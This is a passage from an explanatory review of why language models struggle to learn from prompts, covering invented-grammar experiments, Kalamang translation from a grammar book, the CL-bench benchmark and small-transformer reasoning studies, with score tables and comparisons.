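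Thirty-two strings almost certainly show every alternative in this grammar, though a learner still has to work out how they combine. Fine-tuning could repeat the same strings up to 50 times, but repeating them in the prompt made results worse, so prompting couldn't benefit from extra passes in the same way.

Changing the symbols gives clearer evidence that something besides the number of examples limited the models. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced its digits with Latin letters or with tokens that are rare in training data. An ideal learner would do equally well with any of these symbols. The change barely affected fine-tuning, but prompting Qwen2.5-7B worked much less well with some symbols than others, and worst with the rare tokens.

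Fine-tuning lost its advantage over in-context learning when the test language differed from the one in the examples. Ghosh and colleagues created test languages by changing one to five grammar rules, and both methods did well only on the closest language. They tested only full fine-tuning, on models without instruction training, so the results may differ for LoRA or chat models.

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

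The language Kalamang has almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues published a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using reference material in its prompt. The material is a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentence pairs, according to *Cartridges* (2025). Tanzer and colleagues suggested that models could learn from the grammar book how to translate, much as a linguist might.

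The book contains explanations and more than 1,200 translated example sentences, so it wasn't clear which the models were using. Aycock and colleagues separated the two in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The table shows Gemini 1.5 Flash's chrF++ scores on 100 test sentences. A gloss annotates a sentence's meaning and grammar word by word.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
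|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| A small selection of the book's sentence pairs | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| All the book's sentence pairs | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| The same pairs with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's pairs, word list and the test's other pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
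| Whole book, word list and the test's other pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Aycock and colleagues conclude that nearly all the improvement came from the sentence pairs. This is convincing for translation into English, where the explanations made almost no difference once the pairs were in the prompt. For translation into Kalamang, they compared the whole book with the glossed pairs and estimated that the explanations added 0.7 points. But glosses also contain grammatical information, and the pairs without glosses scored 7.8 points below the whole book, so some of the book's grammar may have helped.

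For translation into Kalamang, a prompt with 800 tokens of selected sentence pairs scored 12.3 points higher than one with all the pairs and 4.5 points higher than one with the whole book. This would be expected if the model used long text poorly, although the selection may also have favoured pairs that suited the sentence being translated. The prompts also contained too little evidence. Adding the test's other sentence pairs to the book's pairs and word list raised scores by 6.0 points for translation into Kalamang and 11.9 points for translation into English.

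Grammar was more useful in a condensed form and for other tasks. Aycock and colleagues wrote a prompt listing standard features of Kalamang, such as its word order. When the model had to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, it did up to 8% better with this list than with the whole grammar book.

For Nepali and Guarani, which do appear in training text, the sentence pairs beat the full grammar books by up to 4 points. When translating into Kalamang, a small translation model fine-tuned on the Kalamang pairs came within 0.2 points of Gemini given the whole book.

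### New laws, manuals and experimental data

Some tasks require a model to learn from a document first, such as a grammar book. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 such contexts, with 1,899 tasks. Experts invented some of the material, altered existing facts or used obscure and recent sources. One context describes the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. Another documents a drone delivery company's software, and the model has to turn requests into commands. Most contexts are documents rather than lists of solved examples, so the benchmark covers more than in-context learning from demonstrations.

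Ten leading models, all with reasoning on, solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%. The average was 11.8% in the hardest category, where models must find patterns in experimental data or work within a simulated environment. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so hardly any of the successes came from prior knowledge. Several generations of models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

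Dou and colleagues found that models often ignored information in the context, and that weak long-context reasoning and failures to follow instructions also contributed to their errors. Context length is unlikely to be the main difficulty, because the contexts average 10,400 tokens, a small part of a modern context window.

The grading is also strict. Experts wrote an average of 16.6 criteria per task. If a model must meet all of them and has an independent 92% chance of meeting each, it will solve only about 25% of tasks. A low score can therefore result from missing one or two details rather than from learning nothing.

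Missing information explains very few of the failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its context, and found 71.6% stated explicitly. Only 0.4% were impossible to derive, and the rest were too short to judge. The paper also tested 12 existing methods for making better use of the context, which brought only limited gains over putting the whole context in the prompt.

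### Weighing the three explanations

Too little evidence best explains failure when the answer depends on facts that the demonstrations don't contain. *AdapShot* reports that Llama 3.2 3B scored only 23% on TriviaQA with 1,024 demonstrations. Those examples can show how long an answer should be, but one general-knowledge question rarely contains the answer to another. Similarly, reasoning can't reveal a Kalamang word that the prompt never mentions. An invented grammar is different because a few dozen strings contain most of the information, and fine-tuning makes better use of it than in-context learning does.

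Models' poor use of long text explains why results sometimes get worse as evidence is added. *AdapShot* gives another example, in which Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging whether a sentence answers a question fell from 78.0% with 256 demonstrations to 66.7% with 1,024. But length can't explain most of the failures on de Wynter's tasks, because accuracy there generally rose as prompts grew.

Those tasks provide the best evidence that models may fail to carry out a rule. All four models averaged below 60% even when the prompt described the task. Unreadable answers account for some of the low scores, but finding the rule can't have been the only difficulty. One type of prompt also included the formal grammar that produced the items. GPT-4o averaged 58% with the grammar and 56% without it, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 54% and 57%, and the other two models did no better with it. This comparison is weaker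 evidence because the usual description already told the models what to do.

Checking a long maze or counting 0s takes many small steps, and a model that answers immediately has nowhere to record them. To study this, Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained networks of about a million weights to find the most deeply nested bracket and list the ones around it. At depths missing from the middle of the training range, networks that wrote out intermediate steps got 98.0% right, and those that answered directly got 80.5%. Replacing the steps with dots reduced accuracy to 4.3%, so the content of the steps mattered.

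However, written steps didn't give the networks a fully general method. At depths greater than any in training, accuracy was 66.7% with steps and 50.9% without. At depths below the training range, where solutions needed more steps than the networks had practised, writing out the steps lowered accuracy. These networks learned by training, so the experiment is evidence about carrying out a rule rather than finding one in a prompt.

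A model may also be unable to learn a rule from a prompt at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, gave a GPT-2 model mathematical functions of a kind it hadn't seen in training. It behaved as if it were fitting the demonstrations with a function of a kind it had been trained on. More demonstrations would improve such a fit but never produce the right rule. The model never found the rule, although its errors look like a failure to carry it out.

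De Wynter left out reasoning models and expects them to do better on the nine tasks, though still inconsistently. Testing a reasoning model with only the rule, and then with only demonstrations, would separate the difficulty of applying a rule from the difficulty of finding it.
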